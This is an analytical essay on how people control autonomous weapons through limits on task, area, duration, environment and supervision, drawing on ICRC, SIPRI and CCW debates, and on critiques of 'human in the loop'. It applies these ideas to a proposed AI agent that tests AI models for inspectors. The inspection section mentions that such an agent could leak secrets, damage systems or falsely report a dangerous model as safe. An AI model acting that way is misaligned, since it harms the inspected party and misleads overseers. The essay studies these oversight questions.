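# Controlling autonomous systems through limits on use, environment and supervision: from weapons to AI evaluation agents

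## Autonomous weapons, human control and inspection by AI agents: the background

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. People can still control such a weapon, mostly beforehand, by limiting its task, area and running time and by choosing surroundings in which it can do little unwanted harm. They also keep someone at hand who can stop it. This approach grew out of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, and *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) sets it out in practical terms. It may also suit other autonomous systems, such as an AI agent that tests other AI models for international inspectors, who would otherwise have to approve everything it does.

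### What makes a weapon autonomous

The definition above comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that protects victims of armed conflict and promotes the law of war. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper that first appeared in October 2025, also explains how these weapons work. A person activates the weapon, which then needs no further human input to act. Its sensors measure things like heat, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or radar reflections, and the weapon compares the readings with a target profile, a general pattern that represents a type of target. If they match, it strikes. Because the surroundings trigger the strike, the person who activated the weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, when or where.

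A sea mine is the simplest example. A crew lays the mine in a strait and arms it. Its sensors detect the magnetic field and engine noise of passing ships, and it explodes when these match a profile the crew chose. The crew does not choose the particular ship, which may arrive the same night or months later and may be a ferry.

The close-in gun on a warship leaves much less undecided. It is the ship's last defence against incoming missiles. A radar tracks approaching objects, and the gun fires at those whose speed and course match a missile's. It works only in the air around the ship, and an operator normally watches and can stop the attack. Even so, the operator who sets the gun to automatic does not know which missile will come, from which direction, or when.

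A loitering munition is a drone with a built-in warhead. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, it waits around a predefined area until either an operator on the ground or its own sensors locate a target, and then attacks. It is an AWS in the ICRC's sense only when its sensors, rather than a person, pick the target, in which case the user has fixed little more than an area and a target profile.

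An AWS does not need artificial intelligence. Even a mine with a simple trigger qualifies. The ICRC excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target a person has already chosen, and software that only advises a human, even if they are sophisticated. Relying heavily on machines does not make a weapon autonomous either. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, give the example of a fighter pilot who has seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot knows about the enemy only through sensors and processors, and computers guide the missile. But the pilot still chooses to attack that particular aircraft at that moment, which the user of an AWS does not do.

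According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. Mines are the major exception. Armies used them with far fewer restrictions, and the harm to civilians led many states to ban anti-personnel mines. The ICRC worries that the limits on autonomous weapons are now loosening, because militaries are investing in swarms, AI for targeting and loitering munitions for attack, against more kinds of target and in more kinds of place.

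### The law that binds the user

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, places duties on people, not weapons. In an attack, these duties fall on the weapon system's users, meaning anyone who plans, decides on or carries out its use. A commander, the staff who prepare the mission and the operator at the console can all be users of the same system. Three IHL rules matter most here.

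- Distinction: the parties to a conflict must always distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives. They may direct attacks only against combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives.
- Proportionality: nobody may launch an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
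- Precautions: users must do everything feasible to verify their targets, and must choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm. If it turns out that the target is not military, or that the civilian harm would be disproportionate, they must also call off the attack or suspend it.

All three call for a judgement about a particular target in particular circumstances, which can change. A house that enemy soldiers occupy is a military objective, but it generally stops being one once they have left and no longer use it. A soldier with a rifle can look again before firing, whereas the user of an AWS has to judge the strike before knowing its specific target or timing.

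How hard this is depends partly on when an attack begins, and lawyers disagree about that. On one reading, it begins only when the weapon detects or selects something to strike. Boulanin and colleagues place the beginning at activation, because from that moment the weapon directly endangers any person or object in the area that fits the profile. The ICRC takes the same view because only humans can make the legal assessment, and with an AWS they can make it only before activation. This seems the better reading, because under the other, the attack may well begin when nobody is there to apply the law. But it puts a heavy burden on users, who must answer in advance for every strike the weapon could make while it runs.

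### The UN talks and the argument over "control"

States have discussed these weapons mainly under the 1980 UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose protocols restrict or ban weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. UNODA's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* (LAWS are lethal autonomous weapons systems) begins with a 2013 report by Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. The member states responded with a first informal meeting of experts in 2014. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has met since 2017 and is open to every member state.

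The talks never produced an agreed definition. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin describe the delegations' disagreements in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. Russia wanted to discuss future systems with advanced AI and exclude existing weapons. India proposed the ability to learn, or to redefine a mission independently, as a key characteristic, which Costa Rica and Peru found too restrictive. Many delegations concluded that it would be more productive to set the technology aside and ask what people must do when they use force. The disagreement about the weapons themselves has since narrowed a little. Six states, including the United States, submitted a proposal to the group (CCW GGE on LAWS, *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies*, 2022) that singled out systems whose operator has not identified a specific target before activation, which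 is close to the ICRC's description.

The shift in focus to people shaped the 11 guiding principles that the member states adopted in November 2019. The first is that IHL applies fully to all weapons systems, including any lethal autonomous ones. The second is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, since accountability cannot pass to machines. The third, which the group added last, is that human–machine interaction may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life and should ensure that the weapon's use complies with the law. Others cover legal reviews of new weapons, hacking, theft by terrorists, and the need to avoid describing the technology in human terms.

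States affirmed all this "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and those discussions have been slow. A draft by the CCW GGE on LAWS, *Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), still contains the sentence about accountability and machines almost word for word. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. In November 2026, they agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

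The principles do not specify how much human involvement is enough, or what kind. The best-known answer is "meaningful human control". Horowitz and Scharre trace the phrase to a 2013 report on British policy by Article 36, a non-governmental organisation, and it was a major theme by the first CCW meeting in May 2014. Some people used it to mean a principle of design and use that helps soldiers obey the existing law. Others meant a new legal requirement, and thought a weapon that failed it should be illegal even if someone could use it in full compliance with every other rule. Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition the phrase might be no more than a catchphrase. They proposed three components: operators make informed, conscious decisions; they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful; and designers, testers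 and trainers have done the work that makes the weapon controllable.

American delegates preferred "judgment" to "control", arguing that it was more meaningful and that "control" was open to conflicting interpretations. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Australia proposed "system of control", meaning the whole chain of direction from design and training to use. Other states suggested human responsibility, supervision, involvement or authority. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that most states kept using "human control", but that the group removed it as a stand-alone phrase from its 2019 report at the insistence of the US delegation.

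"Appropriate" seems no improvement on "meaningful", because it is no more exact. A commander cannot learn from either word how long a weapon may run or who has to watch it. The same is true of the familiar labels "in the loop" (a human authorises each action), "on the loop" (a human watches and can intervene) and "out of the loop" (a human does neither). Boulanin and colleagues observe that the competing terms all reflect the same need for people to exert some form of control, and that the disagreement is over how and when.

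### The report by SIPRI and the ICRC

That disagreement was the subject of a joint project between the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that studies conflict, armaments and disarmament. The Dutch, Swedish and Swiss foreign ministries funded the project. On 17 and 18 June 2019 the two organisations held a workshop in Stockholm with lawyers, engineers, military specialists and campaigners. Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski, who chaired the GGE that year, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 both attended.

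Some of the experts held that the legal difficulties are technical, so users can give a more sophisticated weapon more tasks and need to control it less during an attack. Others held that IHL requires human judgement however capable the machine is. Both groups still agreed on the minimum practical measures that users should take. This agreement is the best reason to take the resulting scheme seriously, because it means the scheme does not depend on a forecast about technology. However, the findings are the four authors' own, and the participants do not necessarily share them.

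When SIPRI (2020) announced the report in June 2020, its lead author Vincent Boulanin named as the main concern that these weapons are "triggered by the environment". The report's remedy is a combination of control measures, meaning any limits or arrangements that keep the effects of an autonomous system within what its user intends and can foresee. It sorts them into three types:

- Parameters of use are limits on the system itself: its task or targets, its area, its duration, its effects and the rules for shutting it down.
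- Control over the environment means choosing or arranging the place of operation so that whatever the system must not harm is absent.
- Human–machine interaction covers the arrangements that let people supervise the running system, intervene in it and switch it off.

For example, a navy could set a sea mine to disarm itself after a week, keep merchant ships out of the strait for that week, and maintain a link that lets an officer turn the mine off early.

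### An AI agent as inspector

Boulanin and colleagues wrote only about weapons, but their starting point, a user who activates a system without knowing exactly what it will do, also applies to inspecting AI models. States might agree on limits for advanced AI models, for instance that nobody may release a model that can help to build a biological weapon. An inspectorate is the international body that checks compliance with such an agreement, and the inspected party is the state or company whose models it checks. Because the testing is laborious, the inspectorate might hand much of it to an evaluation agent, an AI system that plans and runs tests on another AI model and reports the results.

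As of December 2026, no agreement between states has created an international body with the right to inspect AI models the way the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear material. Inspection by evaluation agents is therefore a proposal that has not been put into practice.

An inspector who starts the agent knows which model it will test and what the test should find out, but not which questions the agent will ask the model, which programs it will write and run, or which files it will open on the inspected party's computers. Each step depends on the results of the previous one, and the tested model's answers trigger the agent's actions much as a passing ship triggers a naval mine.

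Unlike a weapon, an inspection agent does not kill anyone, but it can leak the inspected party's secrets, damage that party's computers, or report that a dangerous model is safe. The rules on attacks do not apply to it, so the inspector cannot use IHL to decide what to be sure of before starting the agent.

The obvious safeguard is step approval, in which a person authorises each of the agent's actions before the agent takes it. An inspected party has good reason to ask for this, since the agent would be working among its most valuable secrets. In the debate on weapons, some ethicists similarly hold that a human must reason about every use of force, and Boulanin and colleagues point out that a strict version of this view would rule out nearly all AWS. The view rests on the dignity of the people whom the weapon may kill and the moral responsibility of those who use it. The dignity argument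 does not apply to a software test, so the case for step approval has to rest mostly on what it prevents. Step approval is also slow, because one evaluation may take thousands of steps and the agent can work no faster than a person can read and approve them.

The alternative to step approval is to set limits beforehand in a mandate, the document that defines what an inspection or an evaluation agent may do: which model it may test, on which computers, for how long, with what access, and who can stop it. The question is whether such limits can replace step approval for some or all of the agent's actions and still give the inspectorate a result it can trust while protecting the inspected party's secrets.

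## Why "in, on or out of the loop" does not measure control

Step approval would keep a human "in the loop", a term that officials, campaigners and technology companies often use when discussing autonomous systems. The labels "in", "on" and "out of the loop" describe only a person's position relative to one decision. They leave out what that person knows, how long they have to think, and what other people decided beforehand. A person in the loop therefore does not always have more control than a person on it or out of it, so an inspectorate cannot choose between them by label alone.

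### Where the labels come from

The expression comes from control engineering. A thermostat runs a closed loop: it measures the temperature, adjusts the heating and measures again. If someone reads a thermometer and turns the heating up by hand, that person is the human in the loop. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) finds the expression in a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA that divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks this division worked well for many years, until systems became more complex.

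Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, applied the three labels to weapons in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*. A human is in the loop if they command each attack, on the loop if they can override the weapon, and out of the loop if they have no part in what it does. The boundaries were unclear from the start, since Human Rights Watch also argued that a weapon under very limited supervision should count as out of the loop, even if an operator is formally watching it.

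### What the American directive requires

Also in November 2012, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, the first national policy on autonomous weapons. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive aimed to reduce the chance and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. It does not require a human in the loop, though people often cite it as the source of such a rule. Horowitz (2025), who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive in 2023, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the words "human in the loop" are intentionally absent from it.

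The directive distinguishes weapons by who selects the target. Its definition of an autonomous weapon is close to the ICRC's. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the single target or particular group that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) labels autonomous weapons "out of the loop", autonomous weapons that an operator can monitor and halt "on the loop", and semi-autonomous weapons "in the loop".

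The actual standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", applies to all of them. An American government paper of August 2018, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a flexible term. The right level of judgement can differ between weapons, between kinds of warfare, and even between functions of the same weapon. People can exercise that judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without having to steer it by hand.

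The standard is vague, but the directive also has more exact requirements, none of which depends on whether anyone is in the loop. Testers must establish that a weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intends, and that it will otherwise stop or request more input from the operator. If the weapon's operating state changes, for example through machine learning, they must test it again. Senior officials review many autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before fielding. Defensive weapons that protect ships and bases are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not cover mines.

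The most recent version whose contents are well documented dates from January 2023. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary, warning that weaker safeguards and reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm, and that adversaries might trigger such incidents by manipulating hastily fielded weapons (DefenseScoop, *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) reported that the update was still pending in late July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since.

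### Which loop?

The AIM-120 AMRAAM is an American air-to-air missile. A pilot picks an enemy aircraft and fires, so a human is in the loop at launch. In the last part of the flight, the missile steers by its own radar without the pilot, so the human is out of the loop. Both descriptions are correct, because one refers to the decision to fire and the other to the steering. The Congressional Research Service avoids this ambiguity by asking only who selected the target, and therefore classes such "fire and forget" missiles as human-in-the-loop weapons.

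This convention works for one missile fired at one aircraft, but less well for a mission that involves many decisions. The US Air Force is developing the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed jet that will fly alongside a piloted fighter. In 2022 Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, compared the pilot to someone calling plays in American football. DiNapoli asks whether calling the play puts the pilot in the loop, and finds that experts would disagree. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, considers a human who only gives the initial order to be out of the loop, so by his usage many ordinary missions would have no human in the loop. James Baker, a judge who wrote a book on AI and national security, holds that with AI a human is always in the loop in some way, because a human writes the code and chooses to deploy the machine.

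Horowitz blames much of the confusion on officers who mix up two levels. There is always a human in the loop at the operational level, because someone authorises the use of force, approves the mission and sends the units. There may be nobody at the tactical level, where the weapon meets its target. Two officials can therefore both promise a human in the loop and mean different things. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes widening the loop further by treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right, as well as the drone that delivers the explosive.

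Even if everyone agrees on what "the loop" means, a weapon's label may not be fixed. The Army's C-RAM, a gun that shoots down incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, can operate with a human taking part in each engagement, only overseeing it, or not involved at all. Tan notes that some weapons able to run fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because of policy. This is a problem for any agreement that relies on the labels, because an outsider could examine such a weapon thoroughly and still not know which label applies, and its owner could change the label with an order.

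### A human who is present but does not decide

Horowitz mainly objects that talk of a loop makes people imagine continuous supervision, which even conventional weapons do not have. Nobody supervises an artillery shell in flight. The Phalanx, the US Navy's close-in gun since 1980, is normally under an operator's direct control. If more missiles or aircraft approach than a person can track, the operator switches it to an automatic mode, in which it fires faster than any human could. Horowitz finds two human judgements here. A commander authorised the gun's use to protect the ship, and an operator decided when to switch it to automatic mode, but neither approves each burst.

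Horowitz would therefore drop the labels and speak of human judgement and responsibility. Horowitz also wants the United States to field more of these weapons and regards the supposed loop rule as an obstacle. The Phalanx shows that people can exercise judgement before the shooting starts, but it does not show that such judgement is always good enough, and Horowitz does not think it is. Where a weapon operates matters more than the name for its operator's position. On Horowitz's view, autonomous weapons are easier to justify where the battlefield is "cleaner", while an autonomous tank would probably need a large degree of human oversight and a narrower set of missions, because it could meet so many different targets and circumstances.

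The opposite problem arises when a person authorises every attack but hardly thinks about it. In 2014 Article 36, the organisation behind the phrase "meaningful human control", gave the example of someone who presses a fire button each time a light comes on and has no other information. This person is in the loop by any definition, but a relay could do the same job. Jeffrey Thurnher, a military lawyer, had made a similar point in 2012 about operators who rubber-stamp engagements.

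C-RAM operators come close to this in practice. The system detects and tracks the incoming round, and a human has very little time to certify the target before the gun fires hundreds of 20-millimetre rounds. A former operator told the inventor Ray Kurzweil's website that pressing the button that quickly is near the limit of what humans can do. This may not matter much for a mortar round in the air, since almost nothing else looks like one and waiting would get people killed. If the same operator had to certify people or vehicles at that speed, the certification would be worth very little.

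DiNapoli's explanation is that being "in the loop" requires no minimum quality of involvement. Three American law professors, Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, have listed nine roles that people play in automated decisions. Some people correct the machine's errors or stop it in an emergency. Others are there to slow it down, to take the blame, or to keep a job, which the professors call the "warm body" role. A person in any of the nine roles counts as a human in the loop. An inspector who approved thousands of an evaluation agent's steps one after another would also count, even after they had stopped reading them. More time would not remove the problem, because people also tend to trust a machine's suggestions too much.

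### Decisions that people make elsewhere

A strike usually comes late in a long process. American doctrine divides this process into six steps: the commander sets objectives, staff develop targets, staff match weapons to them, the commander decides, units carry out the attack, and the results are assessed. Merel Ekelhof, who studies how armed forces choose targets, has argued that human control is spread over the whole process. DiNapoli draws on her work to criticise the picture of a single decision cycle, which may fit a fighter pilot but does not fit an organisation in which hundreds of people contribute to a strike. The pilot who releases a bomb may know much less about the building below than the analyst who put it on the target list.

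If control is spread out in this way, people can also lose it at a stage that involves no weapon. Israel's Gospel system, which its forces have used in Gaza, analyses intelligence and recommends targets to human analysts. In earlier conflicts the Israeli military often ran out of good targets, but with AI it could find new ones faster than it could attack them. Some press reports have questioned the quality of these targets and predicted greater risk to civilians. A human still approves each recommendation and another may fly the aircraft, so the operation has people in the loop even though software now does much of the work of finding targets.

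The American directive, 3000.09, has the same gap. In a 2020 demonstration, the US Army tested three programs together. TITAN compiled data from many sensors, Prometheus recognised threats in the data and produced coordinates, and FIRESTORM matched each target to a weapon. None of the three is a weapon system, so the directive does not cover them. An officer who fires on their advice is in the loop, but the data the officer receives already reflects most of the choices that led to the shot.

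Design decisions come even earlier. On 21 August 2017 the American destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy first blamed the crew, who had lost track of which station was steering the ship. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, found that the design of the new touch-screen steering system made such errors more likely. In the mode the ship was using, other stations could take over the steering unilaterally. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, but a press investigation found no known consequences for anyone responsible for developing or installing the system. DiNapoli uses the case to show that focusing on the human in the loop can hide what the designers did.

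### DiNapoli's replacement

DiNapoli also objects that the loop puts the machine at the centre and fits the human in around it, although war is a human activity. This objection is more about emphasis than the risk of accidents. DiNapoli therefore proposes that the Pentagon stop using the loop and adopt meaningful human control as its standard for AI in targeting, including software that only recommends targets. DiNapoli defines control as meaningful "if a human maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes".

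People can meet this standard by designing and testing the system, by operating it, or by overseeing it. If they do less of one, they must do more of another. DiNapoli compares this with a father who takes his own four-year-old and a neighbour's child for a walk. He can rely on his own child to stop at the road because he has taught her to do so many times, but he has to stay within reach of the other. Similarly, thorough testing can make up for light supervision, and the supervisor need not check everything.

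The definition is an improvement because it requires understanding, which the fire-button example lacks, and includes people who never see the battlefield. But it has the same defect DiNapoli finds in the loop, because it sets no threshold for how much a commander must understand or how far they must be able to shape the outcome. DiNapoli accepts the vagueness and even calls it a strength, comparing the standard to the "reasonable person" in negligence law. However, courts have made that phrase workable over many cases, and few will ever hear a case about a classified targeting program.

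Testing can also replace supervision only up to a point. Tests can show how often a weapon mistakes a bulldozer for a tank, but not whether there will be a bulldozer in the field on the night the weapon is used. DiNapoli acknowledges that the ICRC doubts whether control during development and deployment can make up for little or no control during operation. To resolve that doubt, someone who knows more than the testers about the particular place and time would have to be involved before the weapon is activated.

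### Grading the human's part

The labels are useful to someone who wants to prohibit a class of weapons, because a ban needs a rule that everyone can understand, such as "a human must authorise every attack". Human Rights Watch wants a ban, so it asks for control over individual attacks, not only over operations as a whole. In its 2022 nuclear policy, the United States similarly promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Horowitz finds the phrase awkward there but thinks it arguably makes sense for weapons so destructive. A crude rule like this can be worth having if delay would do much less harm than a mistake.

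One way to make the line less crude is to grade what the human does. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, proposed a scale that runs from full human deliberation to none. Daniele Amoroso and colleagues later used a version of it, which SIPRI and the ICRC adapted in their 2020 report. They distinguish four types of human deliberation:

1. A person deliberates about a specific target before starting an attack.
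2. Software provides a list of targets, and a person chooses which to attack.
3. Software selects a target, and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. Software selects a target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.

In the usual vocabulary, a human is "in the loop" in the first three cases and "on the loop" in the last, so one label covers three situations that the scale separates. SIPRI and the ICRC warn that a weapon may appear to be under human control but be autonomous in practice if its software lists the targets or submits them for approval. Suppose an operator has eight seconds to approve a target and sees only a symbol on a map. The operator formally selects the target, but the software has already done so, and waiting for approval only adds a short delay. Another operator of the same weapon could really decide if given ten minutes, live video and the right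 to ask for more.

Sharkey attaches conditions to the human's role, and the Committee for Robot Arms Control stated them in 2014. The commander or operator must be fully aware of the situation in the target area and able to react if it has changed since the attack was planned. They must take an active mental part in the attack, with enough time to think about the target, the need to attack it and the likely incidental harm. They must also have a means of stopping the attack quickly. An operator who presses a button every time a light comes on does not meet these conditions.

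The conditions supply the missing threshold, but taken strictly they are hard to meet. Many soldiers lack "full" awareness even with ordinary weapons, and no Phalanx operator could deliberate on each incoming missile as required. The scale also still covers only the moment of selection. Two weapons that allow the same short veto get the same grade, even if one operates over open sea for ten minutes and the other over a town for a week. It therefore makes sense that SIPRI and the ICRC kept "in" and "on" only as sub-types of human–machine interaction, which is one of the three types of control measure in their scheme.

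### Can people control a weapon that is out of the loop?

If control can come from limits that users set beforehand, a weapon may be under control even when nobody can intervene. Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, defends this conclusion for weapons that no human can guide or override after deployment, which Wood calls "off-the-loop" weapons.

Someone who sets a thermostat to 22 degrees controls the temperature of the room, even though the device does the adjusting without understanding their reasons. Wood argues that a weapon can extend its users' will in the same way if they understand it well enough to foresee reasonably well what it will do, and know how to set limits that narrow the possible outcomes. For example, an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations might distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery.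 Its users can keep it away from farmland and building sites, or send it out only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be on their vehicles. They can also require several sensors to agree before it fires. Wood holds that people need to be in what Sean Welsh calls the "policy loop", where people set the rules that the weapon follows, as distinct from the "firing loop", where the weapon carries them out.

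Wood adds that the opposite view excludes too much. Requiring a human to direct each attack would rule out many missile defences that few people object to. Requiring control to always be direct and simultaneous would also make anti-tank mines, fire-and-forget missiles and long-range artillery inherently suspect. Wood therefore calls some definitions of meaningful human control disguised bans, although Human Rights Watch has always been open about wanting a ban.

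An analyst who defers to software that recommends targets still makes every final choice, and so is in the loop throughout, but has handed over their judgement, which Wood calls "will-offloading". The user of an out-of-the-loop weapon, by contrast, has to think about the targets, the bystanders and the limits before releasing it. A person out of the loop can therefore have more control than a person in it, so the three labels do not reliably rank arrangements by how much control people have.

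Wood's conclusion assumes, among other things, that users are competent and can foresee the outcomes reasonably well. Wood compares them to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that civilians might be inside. But the grenade explodes within seconds, in the situation the soldier has just seen. A weapon that searches for tanks all night may still be running when a road crew arrives with a bulldozer to clear the rubble. Wood grants that users must take more extensive precautions as the distance in time and space grows. At some point no precaution will be enough, because users cannot foresee events that far ahead. The law also requires them to cancel an attack when a target turns out not to be military, but they would be unable to do so even if they learned of the road crew. Artillery crews cannot recall a shell either, but it lands within minutes,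 so the situation has less time to change.

Wood also excludes weapons that learn in the field, since their users could no longer rely on the rules they had set. This exclusion is sensible, and it makes the claim considerably narrower than "off-the-loop weapons are permissible" might suggest.

Wood's idea of control is also very broad. On this account, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun but uses it with gross negligence. If so, showing that a weapon is under control does little to show that its use is acceptable. Wood accepts this, and holds that acceptability also depends on legal rules and the circumstances. The defensible conclusion is therefore only that having nobody in the loop does not by itself make the use of a weapon wrong, provided that its users can predict its behaviour and surroundings for as long as it runs.

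Finally, Wood assumes that states and companies act in good faith, arguing that rules would not matter to actors in bad faith. But many people follow a rule because someone might catch them breaking it, and arms-control inspections exist for states that may be tempted to cheat. The assumption is reasonable for a philosopher asking whether a conscientious commander could use such a weapon. An inspectorate cannot assume the good faith of the party it inspects, because that is what it has to check.

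## What the user must be sure of before switching the system on

Wood's defence of weapons that nobody can recall depends on users being able to foresee what the weapon will do. In the SIPRI and ICRC report, Boulanin and colleagues make this foresight a condition for using any autonomous weapon. Users must be reasonably certain about the weapon's effects in the specific place where they use it. They must also exercise judgement and intent in each attack, so that someone has decided to use force and can answer for it. Limits on a weapon's task, area, running time and surroundings are ways to meet these requirements.

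### Certainty and judgement

To be reasonably certain, a user has to understand both the weapon and the place where it will be used, since the user cannot learn from test results alone what will be in the field at the time. Boulanin and colleagues expect users to know enough to predict how the system will operate and with what consequences, but not to know its inner workings. They warn, though, that shallow knowledge causes problems when a complex system fails, as it has for airline pilots whose automated controls behaved unexpectedly.

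Certainty also needs good evidence, because a user can be right by luck. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagines a soldier in a tank who is about to fire at a building when a normally reliable data feed shows civilians in front of it. The enemy has faked the feed, but by coincidence civilians really are there. The soldier's belief is true and reasonable, but the soldier would have believed it even if the street had been empty. Similarly, a commander who concludes from a month-old survey that a valley is empty has not met the first requirement, even if the valley is in fact empty.

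Under the law, what the attacker had reason to expect also matters. In *Out of the Loop*, the American military lawyers Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) give the example of an attacker who reasonably expects five civilian deaths but unpredictably causes fifteen. The attack is not disproportionate if five deaths would not have been excessive.

The requirement of judgement and intent is separate, because a user can be certain of a weapon's effects without having judged whether to use it. An officer who activates a well-tested weapon every evening under a standing order may know its effects very well, but has not considered whether tonight's attack is necessary or lawful. Boulanin and colleagues would want that officer to have a real influence on what the weapon does tonight.

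### Numbers, context and predictability

Boulanin and colleagues group the obstacles under these three headings.

An autonomous weapon acts on measurements, but the law's categories depend on what people are doing and why. In an example from the ICRC, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. If the thief is doing it to help the enemy, they are taking a direct part in hostilities and are a lawful target for as long as that lasts, but nobody may attack them if they are acting for personal gain. Sensors could record the same thing in both cases. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since some states, including France and Belgium, treat it as a surrender, and others, including the United States and Canada, as a request to talk. Proportionality is harder still to express in numbers, because there is no agreed formula for how many civilian deaths are acceptable when destroying a target such as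 a radar.

Context is a difficulty because a target's status can change, as when soldiers leave a house. A civilian truck that an army requisitions to take soldiers to the front stops being a military objective when that use ends, but its shape, heat and speed stay the same. A target can also remain lawful while its surroundings change, for instance when a family shelters beside a parked tank. Users have to plan on assumptions that must still hold when the weapon fires.

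The last difficulty, predictability, affects even simple weapons. A rule such as "if the object is larger than this and hotter than that, fire" is fixed, but its consequences depend on which large, hot objects the weapon encounters. Machine learning can add a second kind of unpredictability if the weapon keeps adapting after activation, because the rule may then change. Engineers can reduce this second kind, but they cannot tell the user where an object such as the requisitioned truck will be hours later.

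### Every possible strike

The ICRC's position paper more strictly requires users to make sure, before activation, that "any and all possible strikes" will comply with IHL, whoever or whatever triggers them, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active. Users must allow for all relevant changes they could reasonably foresee.

This test is stricter than reasonable certainty about the overall effects because it applies to each strike separately. A commander cannot defend a foreseeable strike on a school bus by pointing to 99 correct strikes on tanks. The test still allows some civilian harm, since a strike on a tank may lawfully injure a bystander if the harm is not excessive. It also cannot require that nothing ever malfunction, because no weapon would pass. Elsewhere in the paper, the ICRC asks for "a reasonable degree of certainty" about effects and tells users to account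 for the risks of error, malfunction and enemy deception.

Even with that qualification, few situations meet the requirement. Suppose that four kinds of object could trigger a weapon, in any of ten places, at any hour of the day. That makes 960 combinations, before the user considers who might be standing nearby. The user can't examine each one and has to judge them as a group, which works if they are all alike in the ways that matter legally. For example, a commander can decide in advance how to respond to a hundred missiles approaching a warship over empty sea, because they are in effect one case. But trucks in a city may each need a separate judgment, because some carry soldiers, others carry refugees, and a few will change from one to the other during the day. The ICRC therefore concludes that users can make this assessment only under strict constraints on the weapon and its surroundings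 that keep the number of possible outcomes small.

### When the attack begins

Lawyers who agree on this test could still disagree about when the user has to apply it. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions mostly govern "attacks", which the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines as acts of violence against the adversary. The protocol does not specify when an attack begins or ends, so it could be read as beginning when the user activates the system, as the ICRC and the 2020 report hold, or when the system detects a target.

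In a later SIPRI report, *Identifying Limits and the Required Type and Degree of Human–Machine Interaction*, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) show that if an attack begins when it directly endangers someone, it could begin when the weapon selects a person as its target, when it identifies them as a possible target, or when it is switched on and starts comparing everything in range with its target profiles. The law on mines supports the earliest of these moments. The 1996 CCW protocol on mines prohibits indiscriminate "placement", so the rule applies when soldiers lay the mine, not when it explodes.

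The United States argued in 2019 that merely activating a weapon system might not be an attack. This is plausible for a weapon that someone switches on at its base and that starts searching only when it arrives somewhere else. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac accept that such weapons may be an exception.

Whether an attack begins when a weapon is activated or when it detects a target affects what the commander has to consider. Suppose a commander activates a weapon against military trucks at six in the evening, and at eleven it detects a truck that carried soldiers until nine and now carries refugees. If the attack began at six, the commander had to consider then whether trucks might change hands during the night, and the duty to cancel an unlawful attack applied for all five hours. If it began at eleven, there was perhaps a second to take precautions, and a lawyer could argue that nothing more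 was feasible. International humanitarian law narrows this difference by also requiring "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations, but that duty is vaguer than the rules on attacks.

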